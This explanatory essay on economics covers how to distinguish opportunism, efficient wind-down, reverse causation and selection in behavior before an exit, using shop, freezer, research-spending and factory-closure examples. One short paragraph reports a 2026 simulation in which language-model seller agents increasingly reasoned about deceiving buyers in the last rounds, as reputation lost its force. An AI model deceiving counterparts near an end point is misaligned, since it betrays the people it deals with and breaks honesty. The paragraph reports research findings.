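# Telling opportunism from efficient wind-down and selection in behavior before an exit

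## Why behavior before an exit is hard to interpret

Managers, sellers, politicians and firms often perform worse shortly before they leave or close. This pattern appears in exit data, the records of how people, firms or AI agents behaved before an exit. A common explanation, which is sometimes right, is that someone with no future in a role has no reason to behave well in it. But at least three other processes can make the last months look just as bad, and economists have spent decades trying to tell these causes apart.

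Suppose a shop closes at the end of May. In April and May, the queues are long, half the shelves are empty, and staff argue with customers who return faulty goods instead of giving them refunds. Someone who sees only those two months could explain them in four ways.

The owner may be cheating by keeping money that belongs to customers, knowing they cannot punish the shop once it has closed. This is opportunism, which means gaining at the expense of someone to whom one owes a duty, because the exit removes the consequences.

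The owner may instead be winding the business down sensibly. There is no point in ordering stock in May that would sell in August, or in training an assistant who will be out of work in June. Efficient wind-down means cutting effort or investment whose total benefits, to everyone affected, no longer cover its cost before the end.

Poor performance may have caused an exit even when the exit seems to have caused the poor performance. This is known as reverse causation. For example, a shop may close because its owner fell ill, service collapsed, and customers left.

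Alternatively, the shop may always have been bad. Its service may have been just as poor two years earlier, and shops like it are the ones that fail, so it would compare badly with the survivors in any month. This is called selection, a difference between leavers and stayers that would exist even if no exit were near.

All four can be true of one shop at once, and real cases are just as hard to untangle. Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, found that eBay sellers receive more negative feedback just before they exit than their lifetime average. This looks like opportunism, but in an account of the work for NYU Stern they acknowledge that an outside event may have worsened the service first, and the bad record may then have driven the seller out. Research on chief executives is also hard to interpret. Liu and Liu (2020), in *CEO horizon problem and characteristics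 of board of directors and compensation committee*, describe one study that found cuts in research spending before executives left and another that attributed such cuts to the firm's poor performance. Murphy and Gibbons (1992), in *Does Executive Compensation Affect Investment?*, had expected cuts but found that spending tended to be largest in the final years.

### The last-period argument

People suspect opportunism before an exit because a business that is about to close has less reason to protect its reputation. Much good conduct in trade is not enforced by courts. A shop refunds 20 dollars on a faulty kettle because the customer will come back and will talk to the neighbors. Telser (1980), in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, argues that when no outsider enforces an agreement, a party breaks it off if, and only if, it expects to gain more by stopping now than by continuing. If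 the customer's goodwill is worth 50 dollars in later sales, the owner pays the refund. As a known closing date approaches, there are fewer later sales to lose. In the last week there are none, so the owner gains more by keeping the 20 dollars.

It removes only that penalty. An owner who is honest, fears being taken to small-claims court, or plans to open another shop across town still has a reason to pay. The last-period argument establishes that owners have an opportunity to cheat, but how many take it is an empirical question.

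Game theorists push the argument further by backward induction, which means solving the last period first and working back to the present. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, set it out using a game that Reinhard Selten devised. A chain store faces a series of would-be competitors, one at a time. Each time one enters, the store can fight, at a loss, or give way. Fighting is worth the loss only if it frightens off later competitors. The store gives way to the last competitor because there is nobody left to frighten off. The next-to-last competitor can work out that fighting it would not change what happens later, so the store will give way to it too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier competitor, so every competitor enters and the store never fights.

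If this reasoning applied all the way back to the first period, conduct would be bad from the start, and exit data would show no decline before the end. Some other factor is therefore needed to explain a late decline.

One possible explanation is that entrants are uncertain about the store's character. Kreps and Wilson let them suspect there is a small chance that the store enjoys a fight. In their worked case the probability is one in ten, and an entrant gains as much from an unopposed entry as it loses from a fight. Until near the end, even a store that hates fighting would fight to protect its reputation. The reputation therefore deters every entrant until only three are left, whether the game began with twenty or two hundred, and then fails.

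Uncertainty about dates can also sustain cooperation. *Private Information about the Game Horizon* (Salmi 2024) models two partners who each know when they will leave but not when the other will. In every period a partner can either work, which lowers her own payoff by *P* and raises the other's by *R*, or shirk. She always shirks in her own last period. One period earlier she still works, because her partner probably expects to stay longer and will reward her for it in the next period. If the two dates are independent, cooperation up to that last period can be sustained whenever δ² is at least *P*/*R*, where δ is the chance that a partner who is there now will still be there next period. If both dates are public, cooperation disappears altogether. For the shop, then, it matters whether the customers, as well as the owner, know about the closing.

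Artificial agents can show the same late change. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) simulated a market where language models acted as sellers, restrained only by their reputations. Reasoning about deception was sparse early on and rose sharply in rounds eight to ten, near the end.

In theory, opportunism causes a drop before a known end, but efficient wind-down and reverse causation predict a drop too. Selection predicts no drop, because the shop that exits was always bad, but it also makes leavers look worse than stayers in any comparison of their last months. Poor figures just before an exit are therefore weak evidence for any one of the four explanations.

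### Splitting the gap

Let *Y*(*h*) be an agent's performance when it expects to remain in its role (or, for an organization, to keep operating) for *h* more periods. The number *h* is the agent's horizon. Because the horizon is an expectation, a shop that burns down overnight had a long horizon on its last day of trading, although its records stop there. An analyst who counts back from the fire will get the horizon wrong for every month.

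Performance here is the percentage of customers served without a complaint. At the start of April the closing shop has two months left, so its score is *Y*(2). If the same shop had three years left on its lease that April, its score would be *Y*(36), which nobody can observe.

That missing number is a counterfactual, which the Cornell Policy Group's *Potential Outcomes Framework* defines as the unrealized outcome that a unit would have had under a different treatment from the one it received. The same difficulty arises in every field. In a textbook passage, *Problem of causal inference*, a patient called Joyce lives another four years on the standard treatment but would have died after one year with a new surgery. Her doctor sees only the outcome of the standard treatment.

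Observers make do with substitutes, and the obvious substitute for the closing shop is a group of shops that stay open. Write *L* for leavers and *S* for stayers, and let each *Y* now stand for a group's average. The observed gap between the groups is then

$$Y_L(\text{near}) - Y_S(\text{distant}) = \big[Y_L(\text{near}) - Y_L(\text{distant})\big] + \big[Y_L(\text{distant}) - Y_S(\text{distant})\big]$$

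The right-hand side subtracts the leavers' unseen score and adds it back, so the equation holds whatever the numbers are. The first bracket is the horizon response, which is the change in behavior caused by the end being near, whether or not that change is benign. The second is the remaining gap, which is how far the leavers would have fallen short of the stayers in the same months if the end had been distant for both groups.

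Each bracket mixes two of the four explanations. The horizon response contains efficient wind-down (the empty shelves) and opportunism (the refused refunds). It may also include a little that is neither, such as the effect of an assistant being distracted by a job search. The remaining gap contains lasting differences in type and recent shocks that caused the exit (reverse causation). Statisticians tend to call this whole gap selection bias, since the illness in March also makes the leaver differ from the stayers for reasons unrelated to the approaching exit. Separating the two is still useful because they leave different histories. A shop that was always bad would already have been bad two years ago, when the shop whose owner fell ill in March was still fine.

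Potential-outcomes notation relies on two assumptions that are hard to defend when studying exits. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) lists both as standard. The first, no interference, is that a unit's outcome does not depend on what happens to other units. But when one shop closes, its customers go to nearby shops, and the queues there get longer. The second is that each level of the treatment has only one version. "Two months left" has many, because the owner may be retiring, the landlord may want the building, or the bank may have called in the loan. Combining versions can even give an estimate the wrong sign. *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment* (Caetano, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) shows that when a researcher adds several treatments into one score, the estimated effect of the score can be negative even though every component has a positive effect. An index of how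 close a firm is to closing, built from layoffs, unpaid suppliers and canceled orders, could have the same problem.

### What a random end date can settle

Whether data could ever separate these components is a question of identification. In *The Identification Zoo*, Lewbel (2018) calls a quantity identified if, given one's model, unlimited data of the kind at hand would determine it uniquely. If two different values of the quantity would generate exactly the same data, collecting more of it cannot tell them apart.

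In each of three invented towns, closing shops serve 80 percent of their customers without a complaint in the last two months, and shops that stay open serve 95 percent.

| Percentage points | Town A | Town B | Town C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Efficient wind-down | −7 | −1 | 0 |
| Opportunism | −1 | −7 | 0 |
| Recent shocks that caused the exit | −4 | −4 | −10 |
| Lasting differences in type | −3 | −3 | −5 |
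| **Observed gap** | **−15** | **−15** | **−15** |
| Gap if lots decide who closes | −8 | −8 | 0 |

Comparing closing shops with open ones gives a 15-point difference in all three towns. But the approaching end leads mostly to sensible economies in town A, leads to a good deal of cheating in town B, and changes nothing in town C.

Suppose one landlord owns all the premises in a town and draws lots to decide which half of the shops lose their leases in two months and which half keep them for three years. This end date is exogenous, meaning that something unrelated to the agent's performance determines it, such as a random draw or a legal term limit. Lewbel uses a coin flip as a simple example of identification. When the coin decides who gets a treatment, the average effect equals the difference in average outcomes between those who got it and those who did not. The landlord's draw puts good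 and bad shops, and lucky and unlucky ones, in both groups in about equal proportion, so the part of the gap due to those differences goes to zero. That leaves only the horizon response, which is 8 points in towns A and B and zero in town C.

Even this result depends on two conditions. The first is that shops closing in the ordinary course of business respond to a near end as the average shop in the lottery does. The last row of the table is based on that assumption, but those shops may respond more or less strongly. The second is that shops stay in the records after the draw. Lewbel recalls Abraham Wald's wartime work on damaged aircraft, where the hits fell at random but analysts could inspect only the planes that came back. Similarly, if the shops most inclined to cheat close the week after the draw, the comparison will miss the cases it was meant to detect.

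If all of that goes well, the lottery rules out town C but still does not distinguish town A from town B. Both have the same horizon response, so even a sample of a million shops would not separate them. Performance scores and end dates, including random ones, do not identify how much of the response is opportunism.

To tell the two towns apart, an observer has to know something about the particular cuts. An empty shelf and a refused refund may each lead to one complaint, and they count equally in the score. But the stock for that shelf would not have sold before the shop closed, while the refund was worth 20 dollars to the customer whether or not the shop would exist in June. The observer therefore has to judge who gains or loses from each cut and by how much, and also what the shop owes the customer, who has a claim to the refund but not to a full range of sizes in the last week of May.

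Laboratory games come closest to settling these questions in advance. Salmi notes that in experiments with a finite horizon, mostly versions of the prisoner's dilemma, subjects cooperate, but much less often toward the end. The experimenter chose the end date, so the players' conduct cannot have caused it. In a game with Salmi's payoffs, *R* exceeds *P* in the last round just as in the first, so a player who stops working destroys more value than she saves. This rules out efficient wind-down. Whether she is being opportunistic still depends on whether she owed her partner the work, which cannot be determined from the payoffs.

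## How efficient wind-down differs from opportunism

Working out who gains and who loses from a cut is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose an owner who will leave in *T* periods can spend *c* dollars now on something that will earn her *a*ₜ dollars in period *t*. If the interest rate is *r*, the spending pays for her when

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{a_t}{(1+r)^t} > c$$

This private rule leaves out whatever the asset yields after she has gone, and whatever it yields to other people in the meantime. A joint rule counts both. Let *L* be the number of periods the asset will last, and *b*ₜ its benefit in period *t* to everyone who gets any, including the owner. The money is then worth spending when

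$$\sum_{t=1}^{L} \frac{b_t}{(1+r)^t} > c$$

Stopping an expense that fails both tests is efficient wind-down. An owner will also want to stop an expense that fails only the private test, usually because her horizon is shorter than the asset's life. If she does, other people lose more than she saves.

Take the shop's freezer, and ignore interest. A repair costs $900 and will save $20 a day in electricity and spoiled food, so it breaks even after 45 days. With 60 days left before closing, the repair saves $1,200 and leaves the owner $300 better off. With 30 days left it saves only $600, and she ends up $300 worse off. If the freezer goes to the dump on closing day, its useful life ends when the shop's does, and both rules give the same answer: repair it at 60 days, put up with it at 30. (Interest hardly matters over so short a time. At 10 percent a year it moves the break-even point by less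 than a day.)

Those 45 days are the repair's payoff window, and every kind of spending has its own. A $100 repair with the same daily saving is worth making until five days before closing. An observer can compare an owner's choices with these windows. An owner who turned down the $900 repair four months before closing was not winding down efficiently, unless she had no cash or expected to close much sooner.

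Now suppose a café buys the freezer on closing day and will use it for two years. The repair is worth $14,600 to the café over those 730 days, so the café will pay for it as soon as it notices the fault. The table compares the shop's two options 30 days before closing, which are repairing the freezer and leaving it alone.

| Effect of repairing the freezer | Owner | Café | Both together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
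| Freezer goes to the dump | −$300 | $0 | −$300 |
| Café buys it at a price that reflects its condition | +$600 | $0 | +$600 |
| Café buys it at a price that ignores its condition | −$300 | +$900 | +$600 |

If the price reflects the condition, the café will pay $900 more for a freezer that needs no work. The owner gets that $900 on top of her own $600 in savings, so she makes the $900 repair even though she will be gone in a month. If the café cannot see the fault and pays the same either way, she is $300 better off not making the repair, and the café later spends $900 on it. Together they are $600 worse off than if she had made it, because they miss 30 days of savings. If the café never finds the fault and runs the freezer for two years, it loses the full $14,600.

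A $100 refund that the shop owes a customer does not fit this calculation. Paying it costs the owner $100 and gives the customer $100 on the same day. The total is zero whether the owner has a year left or an hour, so refusing never becomes efficient. Refusing just moves money, so the only loss under the joint rule is the time the customer wastes arguing. Keeping the $100 is wrong because the owner owes it to the customer, which a sum of costs and benefits does not take into account.

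### Three classes of cut

Cuts fall into three classes, depending on whether they cost other people more than they save and whether they breach a duty. The first is efficient wind-down, such as leaving the freezer unrepaired for its last 30 days before the dump. The second is underinvestment that breaks no promise, where the cut costs other people more than it saves but they had no claim to the spending. Selling the café an unrepaired freezer "as seen" may belong here. The third is breach or deceit, which includes keeping the refund and telling the café that the freezer works perfectly.

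Economists who write about opportunism usually start from Oliver Williamson, who made the word a technical term in the study of contracts. *Opportunism and its Critics* (Williamson, 1993) defines it as "self-interest seeking with guile". This includes lying, cheating and stealing, as well as telling less than the whole truth and keeping to the letter of an agreement while violating its spirit.

By that standard, some underinvestment is opportunistic and some is not. An owner who sells the freezer cheaply and points out its worn seal shows no guile, but one who knows about the seal, says nothing and takes the full price shows some, even if the law does not require disclosure. If opportunism is instead defined as breach of a duty, the second sale is opportunistic only if sellers must disclose faults. A shop can also breach a duty without guile, as when it puts up a sign reading "No more refunds"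 and openly keeps money that belongs to its customers.

For someone studying exit data, duty is probably easier to check than guile, because they can look up a warranty or a lease, whereas showing guile requires knowing what the owner knew. Promises that people understood but never wrote down are hard to establish under either definition, but it would be a mistake to treat them all as if no promise had been made.

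Not every breach is opportunistic. Suppose the shop has agreed to supply a hotel with rolls until the end of July but closes in May. Keeping one oven going for two more months would lose the owner $3,000, while the hotel can buy its rolls elsewhere for $400 more than the agreed price. Stopping is efficient, and if the owner sends the hotel $400, nobody is worse off. Williamson likewise says that a well-designed contract anticipates breach when supplying has become inefficient. If the owner keeps the $400, stopping is still efficient, but keeping the money is opportunistic, like the unpaid refund. The same decision can therefore contain both an efficient cut and an opportunistic one, and an observer has to score them separately.

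People also break agreements without meaning to gain from it. *Opportunism is not the only reason why firms exist*, an essay critical of Williamson, argues that defaults on contracts have several other likely causes. A baker may misread an order or fall ill. Williamson himself thought that most people go about their business most of the time with little thought of opportunism, and that contracts need safeguards because of a determined minority. If he was right, a broken promise in a shop's last month should raise suspicion, but it doesn't prove opportunism.

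### Some hard cases

Suppose a chief executive will retire in two years and the firm will carry on without him. A research project would cost $10 million and earn the firm $3 million a year from the third year to the tenth. If his bonus depends on this year's profit, approving the project would reduce his pay, and he would be gone before it earned anything. Dropping the project would save the firm $10 million but lose it $24 million, so this is not efficient wind-down. It also doesn't fit easily into the category of underinvestment that breaks no promise. He never promised to fund this project, but executives owe their company loyalty, and collecting a bonus for giving up its future profits looks like a breach of that duty. He can efficiently cut investments that would lose their value when he leaves, such as the time it would take to learn a planning system that the firm is about to replace.

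Whether a tenant's neglect before moving out is opportunistic may depend on one clause of the lease. A tenant might stop clearing the gutters three months before leaving, although clearing them costs $150 and would save the landlord $2,000 in damp damage next winter. If the lease makes the tenant responsible for the gutters, this is a breach. If it does not, the tenant has underinvested without wronging anyone, and the landlord, who can see the gutters from the street, can hire someone to clear them. If the landlord plans to demolish the building as soon as the tenant leaves, clearing the gutters wastes $150 even when the lease requires it, so a tenant who skips the job breaches the lease without harming anyone.

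An accountant who will retire in June turns down a software course in January. She and her employer both save, and nobody loses. If she were instead moving to a firm that uses the same software, she would still use the skill after leaving, and the joint rule would count the benefit to her and her new employer. Her present employer would still have no reason to pay for the course and no obligation to the new firm, so skipping it would be an ordinary case of underinvestment. Refusing to train her successor would be more serious, because her employer is still paying her to do that.

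A closing firm that stops building goodwill is the easiest of these cases to excuse, up to a point. Goodwill is the value of customers' readiness to come back, and a butcher who is closing for good can stop advertising without harming anyone who has a claim on him. But if he sells the business under its old name, the buyer inherits the goodwill, and cutting the advertising resembles leaving the freezer unrepaired. Using up existing goodwill is harder to excuse. A butcher known for good meat can sell bad meat at the old prices for some weeks before customers notice. He knows they pay those prices because they trust the name, so this is deceit even if he says nothing about the meat.

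### When less research protects shareholders

If investors can see that a research project is good, the shares rise when the retiring executive approves it, and he collects his part of the gain before he leaves, much as the owner of the freezer could with an accurate sale price. But investors often know less about a project than he does. Ramanan and Gong model this difference in *R&D investment, Disclosure and the Horizon Problem* and conclude that shareholders are better off if the firm cuts research spending before its chief executive retires.

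In the model, every project takes two periods. One chief executive spends *X* on research and retires. The successor then puts in follow-up effort *m*, such as designing trials or planning the marketing, and the project earns *θ*(*f*(*X*) + *m*). The function *f*(*X*) rises with research spending at a diminishing rate, and *θ* measures how good the project's prospects are. An executive who expected to stay would raise *X* until *θ̄f′*(*X*) = 1 + *r*, where *θ̄* is the average value of *θ* and *r* is the interest rate. This is the joint rule applied to the last dollar of research, which on average returns one dollar plus interest.

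Before leaving, the retiring executive can learn *θ*, at some cost in time and effort. He may announce what he finds or keep quiet, but he cannot lie. In the simplest version he owns the whole firm and sells it on his way out, so he wants the highest price he can get. He therefore keeps quiet whenever the news is worse than what investors assume on hearing nothing. Investors know this and mark the firm down for silence. They do not mark it down all the way, because he may really not know. If *q* is the probability that he does know, and Φ(*θ*) the probability that prospects are no better than *θ*, he hides everything below a cutoff *θ*\* given by

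$$\theta^* = \bar\theta - \frac{q}{1-q}\int_0^{\theta^*} \Phi(\theta)\,d\theta$$

Suppose a drug is equally likely to be worth any amount from zero to $200 million, and investors think there is an even chance that the executive knows its value. The cutoff is then about $83 million. An executive who learns that the drug is worth $20 million says nothing and sells at a price based on a value of $83 million, and the successor plans the trials as if the drug were worth that much. Letting the outgoing executive run the follow-up himself does not help. He would keep funding a drug he knew to be hopeless, because canceling it would reveal what he knew.

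A smaller project makes such secrets less valuable. Ramanan and Gong describe two benefits for the firm. The executive discloses more, which improves the follow-up, and he puts less effort into searching for news to use selectively. Shareholders pay for that effort through his compensation. The last dollar of research was only just worth spending, so a small budget cut loses almost no value, and even a modest benefit justifies it.

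The saving in effort follows readily from the equations, but the gain in openness is harder to find in them. The size of the project affects the cutoff only by changing *q*. If a smaller project leads the executive to investigate less, *q* falls, silence becomes less suspicious, and the cutoff rises. He then knows less and hides a larger share of what he knows. In the drug example, lowering *q* from one half to one quarter raises the cutoff from $83 million to about $93 million.

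The conclusion also depends on the executive's freedom to choose what to disclose. Ramanan and Gong show that the firm has no reason to cut research if he must publish everything he learns, if he is barred from publishing any of it, or if he cannot sell his shares until the project's results are in. They consider waiting that long to sell impractical, since few executives would wait for all of their pay. Letting him sell 75 percent of his shares on retirement solves only part of the problem. Rewarding him directly for research spending helps, but a cut remains worthwhile as long as some of his pay depends on the share price.

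Their case against the ordinary explanation, that executives cut research to benefit themselves, is less convincing. They argue that an executive cannot secretly skimp on research because the spending is public. But the published figure is a total, so shareholders who see $500 million cannot tell whether the executive has dropped the most promising ten-year project and kept five dull ones. He could do a good deal of harm without cutting the budget.

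Ramanan and Gong illustrate their model with the drug company Eli Lilly. Its research spending fell from 20.75 to 18.76 percent of revenue in two years, and late in 2007, shortly before its chief executive retired, it publicized six planned drugs. One firm is not enough to test the model, and results from studies of departing executives conflict even on whether research spending falls. Xu and Yan, whom Ramanan and Gong cite, provide evidence that bears more directly on the mechanism. They find that patents filed in a chief executive's final year receive fewer later citations than those filed earlier in his tenure, as expected if executives near retirement continue weak projects.

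If the model is right, the research cut is efficient only because the executive conceals bad news. Given his silence, the last dollars of research cost more than they return to all parties combined. If he told his successor what he knew, those last dollars would be worth spending. His opportunism is the concealment, and shareholders cut the budget to limit the damage, so the size of the cut should not be read as a measure of his opportunism.

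### Factories that improved after the closure announcement

In some factories, workers did more as closure approached, whereas in the cases so far the approaching end has only given people reasons to do less. In *Workers' Last Performance*, Bergman and Wigblad (1999) studied four plants under open or latent threat of closure and found surprising increases in productivity, which researchers now call the closedown effect.

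*The Quest for CSR in Closedowns*, by Rydell and Wigblad, describes the example of a pulp mill in the Swedish village of Marmaverken. The owners decided in 1985 to close the mill, which had 250 employees, and shut it in 1989. Its performance reached an all-time high in 1988. Output per worker rose while the workforce shrank.

Magnus Hansson, a business economist at Örebro University, followed closures at ten manufacturing companies between 2002 and 2007. In the Swedish Research Council's *Productivity rises when companies are facing closure* (2008), he describes the same pattern in all ten. Productivity drops when the company announces the decision, because people are angry and worried, and rises once negotiations are over and everyone knows the terms. In his thesis, *On closedowns*, the rise in productivity was statistically significant in three of four closures where management gave workers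 little support.

Bergman and Wigblad credit the improvement to the workers, who took an active part in running production as managers lost interest in maintaining the established order. They reject the obvious explanation, which is fear. In Hansson's similar account, managers were busy with other things, so employees reorganized the work themselves, and people with no formal authority became informal leaders. At one plant he studied closely, there were fewer conflicts and people settled them faster. If this is right, the closures revealed slack that had been there for years, and a horizon response can be positive. A good final year therefore does not show that the approaching end had no effect.

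Part of the closedown effect could be efficient wind-down, because a shorter payoff window makes some work no longer worth doing. Suppose a plant has 90 people on the production line and 10 who do maintenance, training and trials of new products. As closing day approaches, most of what those 10 do stops being worthwhile. If the plant moves them to the line, output rises by 11 percent with the same headcount, even if nobody works any harder. The higher output could also mask opportunism, since a plant can set output records while neglecting repairs that it owes to the next owner of the machines.

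Other things were changing in these plants as well. Temporary workers made up more than 30 percent of the Marmaverken workforce during the countdown. At two plants that the truck maker Scania closed between 2005 and 2008, they made up about half, and the plants had to expand capacity by 30 to 40 percent to meet rising demand. Rydell and Wigblad also chose their cases as examples of good practice, with long notice and serious help in finding new work. Only 15 people at Marmaverken were unemployed when the mill shut. Workers treated this way may well respond differently from workers who get two months' notice and little help.

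Evidence from other settings is mixed. *Workplace Absence in a Downsizing Firm*, by Hassink, Koning and Gaure, studies a Dutch manufacturer that unexpectedly announced in March 2004 that it would move one plant's production abroad. The paper finds signs that low-effort workers at that plant were absent less after the announcement. They may have hoped for a transfer or a decent reference.

Workers under notice of layoff in Sweden became less productive. In *Mandatory Notice of Layoff, Job Search, and Efficiency*, Cederlöf, Fredriksson and colleagues (2025) analyze laws that require firms to warn workers in advance, and expect current production to fall as people look for other jobs and have less reason to work hard. Nekoei (2024) and the same co-authors document the drop in a working-paper version. They also find that longer notice leads to better jobs, because people search more effectively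 while still employed, and conclude that the gains in production seem to outweigh the losses. This is the joint rule applied to a labor market, since the worker and the next employer seem to gain more than the old employer loses. Whether a worker who writes job applications during work hours is being opportunistic depends on what she owes her employer for that time.

The largest declines were at a German bakery chain with 193 shops. Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2021) found that sales fell by an average of 26 percent in shops where the chain announced a closure, and by 7 percent where it announced a sale to another operator. Some customers may have left when they heard the news, so sales are a poorer measure of effort than a factory's output per worker. But sales fell further in shops where employees had felt secure in their jobs, which suggests that the staff contributed to the decline.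 Friebel and colleagues interpret it as a response to a broken bargain, in which employees had worked hard in return for security that the firm then withdrew. This response is hard to place in any of the three classes, because the staff were not cutting back on an investment that was no longer worthwhile, and they believed the firm had broken its promise first.

*The Effect of Announced Downsizing on Workplace Performance* (2016), an earlier version of the study with estimates of 21 and 6 percent, reports that the bakery chain chose to sell or close 57 of its worst-performing shops. Comparing these with the remaining shops would have counted years of weak trading as an effect of the announcement. The researchers instead used differences in when each shop got the news, which they considered plausibly unrelated to its performance.

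## When poor performance causes the exit

The German bakery chain dropped its weakest shops because they were weak, which is a simple case of reverse causation. With chief executives, the causation involves more steps and is harder to detect. Suppose a competitor brings out a better product and a firm's sales fall from $1,000 million to $800 million. The firm sets its research budget at 5 percent of sales, so research falls from $50 million to $40 million. Profits fall too, and a year later the board replaces the chief executive. A researcher who aligns the accounts by departure date will see research drop by a fifth just before he left. But when he signed that budget, he may have expected to stay another ten years. If so, the cut was not a response to his coming departure, which he did not foresee.

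*CEO Turnover, Equity-Based Compensation And Firm's Investment Decisions* (Du and Lin, 2011) describes a study by Denis and Denis of 908 top management changes between 1985 and 1988, none of them related to takeovers. Operating performance fell sharply before forced departures and improved a good deal afterward, but it did not fall before normal retirements. Forced departures were rare, and they resulted more often from pressure by large shareholders, creditors or potential acquirers than from ordinary monitoring by the board.

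Weisbach, whose work Liu and Liu summarize, found that poor stock returns preceded departures at firms where outsiders dominated the board, but not where insiders did. Reverse causation should therefore be strongest where someone is able and willing to fire the executive, and weakest where the executive chooses when to leave.

An executive fired for poor performance may have done nothing wrong. Under what Du and Lin call the scapegoat hypothesis, all managers are equally able, poor performance comes from bad luck, and firing the person in charge serves as a warning to others. They cite Khanna and Poulsen, who compared firms in bankruptcy proceedings with firms of similar size in the same industries and found that managers in both groups had made very similar decisions. If that is typical, poor performance before an exit may be no evidence of how the manager behaved.

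Even a voluntary departure can have the same cause as the investment cuts before it. Ladika and Sautner found that more chief executives chose to leave when their stock options vested early. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2018) link executives' concern for the current share price to cuts in investment.

### Do departing chief executives cut research?

Economists who study opportunism by departing executives usually look at research budgets, partly because of an accounting rule. American firms must charge research and advertising against profit as they spend the money, but they spread the cost of a factory over its life. Canceling $10 million of research therefore adds $10 million to this year's profit, while canceling a $10 million factory that would have lasted 20 years adds at most about $500,000. An executive who wants one last good bonus has reason to cut research but keep the factory, whereas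 falling sales are a reason to cut both.

Dechow and Sloan (1991), in *Executive Incentives and the Horizon Problem*, found a pattern that fits the bonus motive. They studied firms in industries with substantial continuing research and concluded that chief executives spend less on research during their final years in office. The cuts were smaller when the executive owned stock in the firm, as one would expect if stock gives him a stake in what happens after he leaves. They found no evidence that the cuts accompanied poor performance, or lower spending on factories and other assets whose cost firms spread over time in their accounts. One would expect to see both if a competitor's better product had first reduced sales, and the fall in sales had then led to the research cuts and the exit.

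A year later, Murphy and Gibbons reported the opposite, that research and advertising were both highest in executives' final years. They had good reasons to expect cuts. On average, executives had little time left in the job compared with the time many investments take to pay off. Profit-based bonuses were also an important part of executives' pay, and executives responded to them in predictable ways.

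Butler and Newman (1989) compared firms whose chief executive was in his final year with a matched sample of other firms. According to Liu and Liu, Butler and Newman found no evidence of research cuts. Matching directly addresses reverse causation if the pairs are close enough, because a matched firm in the same slump would also have cut research, and the comparison would remove the effect of the slump.

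Murphy and Zimmerman (1993), as described by Du and Lin, identified changes of chief executive from the compensation surveys that *Forbes* published between 1971 and 1989, and tracked spending from five years before each change to five years after. Departing executives did not reduce research spending in their last full year or in the year of the change, but their successors reduced it in the first through fourth years afterward. This may help explain what Murphy and Gibbons found, because if new executives begin by cutting research, spending will be low early in a tenure and will look high by comparison in the last years.

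Murphy and Zimmerman also used simultaneous equations to estimate jointly how performance affects the chance of a change of chief executive and how that change affects spending. With this method and controls for performance, spending on research, advertising and equipment in the year of the change did not differ significantly from spending in the previous five years. But an executive who started cutting this spending three years before retirement would have lowered the five-year baseline, so the test is better at detecting a sudden drop at the end than a gradual one.

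Murphy and Zimmerman then separated firms that had been doing well from those that had been doing badly. From the last full year before the change to five years after it, research and advertising at the good performers were about the same as in earlier years, after adjusting for the market. At the poor performers they were significantly lower. If approaching retirement caused the cuts, the cuts should be largest among executives who retired on schedule, because they knew when they would leave. Murphy and Zimmerman did not find this. Their result is strong evidence that trouble at the firm drives most of the decline. It is less informative about the departing executive's behavior, because his successor was in charge for at least five of those seven years.

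They also looked for signs that executives in trouble had used accruals to hide bad results. Accruals are accounting entries that record income or costs in a different year from the cash, and an executive hiding bad results would use them to raise reported profit. At poorly performing firms, accruals lowered profit in the year of the change. A new executive may have made some of those entries to blame his predecessor and start from a low base, but in that case profits should have rebounded the next year, and accruals stayed negative.

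Cazier (2011), in *Measuring R&D curtailment among short-horizon CEOs*, reviewed the conflicting earlier studies and found that their results varied with the choice of comparison. Most evidence of cuts came from comparing older or longer-serving executives with younger or newer ones. When Cazier followed the same chief executives over time, using a broad sample of American companies from the S&P 1500, he found no sign that they cut research as retirement approached. Comparing different executives also picks up differences between their firms, such as the tendency of research-heavy firms to hire executives with longer careers ahead of them.

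*The CEO career horizon problem* (Lammertink, 2022), a smaller study done as a master's thesis, analyzed 290 large American firms between 2010 and 2020 and got different results from three comparisons. Comparing executives within the same industry gave some support to the usual view that a short horizon discourages research, at least among executives with certain holdings of stock and options. That support disappeared when each firm was compared only with itself, and when the study followed each executive within a firm, research instead rose as retirement approached.

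That reversal may be partly spurious. An executive's horizon shortens by one year every calendar year, so anything that rises steadily over the period will look like a response to the shorter horizon. If research budgets were growing across the economy, they would also have grown in the years before retirement. A researcher can reduce this problem by testing whether spending departs from its trend in the last two years.

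Executives may want to cut research spending before they retire even when a study finds no cuts, because boards can also see the retirement coming and act to prevent them. Cheng (2004), cited by Liu and Liu, found that as chief executives approached retirement, their annual option grants rose and fell with research spending. The link was absent when chief executives had no such reason to cut. Boards may therefore have used option grants to discourage cuts.

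Liu and Liu tested where this protection fails, using 13,606 annual records from S&P 1500 firms between 1998 and 2011. They defined the horizon as the final two years before retirement and controlled for the firm's performance, size and growth prospects. Retiring executives were more likely to cut research when they had more power and when the directors had served longer. So an average change close to zero could still include real cuts at firms with weak oversight.

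On balance, the later studies do not support the idea that departing executives generally cut research. Reverse causation probably explains most cuts at firms in trouble. It less easily explains cuts at firms with a powerful executive and a compliant board, where it is reasonable to suspect opportunism.

### Adjusting for performance

Most of these studies try to remove the effect of performance before they look for an effect of the horizon. In its simplest form, the adjustment is an equation for research spending *R* at firm *i* in year *t*:

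$$R_{it} = a_i + b\,S_{it} + g\,N_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

*S* is sales, and *N* equals one in an executive's final years and zero otherwise. The constant *aᵢ* is what the firm usually spends on research for reasons unrelated to sales, and *ε* is what the equation leaves unexplained. The number of interest is *g*, the change in research spending in those final years beyond what sales would predict.

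For the firm whose sales fell from $1,000 million to $800 million, *b* is 0.05 and *aᵢ* is zero. The equation predicts research spending of $40 million, which is what the firm spent, so *g* is zero and the cut needs no horizon motive to explain it. If the firm had spent only $34 million, the fall in sales would explain $10 million of the cut and leave $6 million unexplained.

The result depends on using the correct budget rule. Suppose half the research budget pays for long-term staff whom the firm would not normally dismiss after one bad year, and only the other half changes in proportion to sales. A 20 percent fall in sales should then reduce research by 10 percent, to $45 million. The same $40 million budget now leaves $5 million of the cut unexplained.

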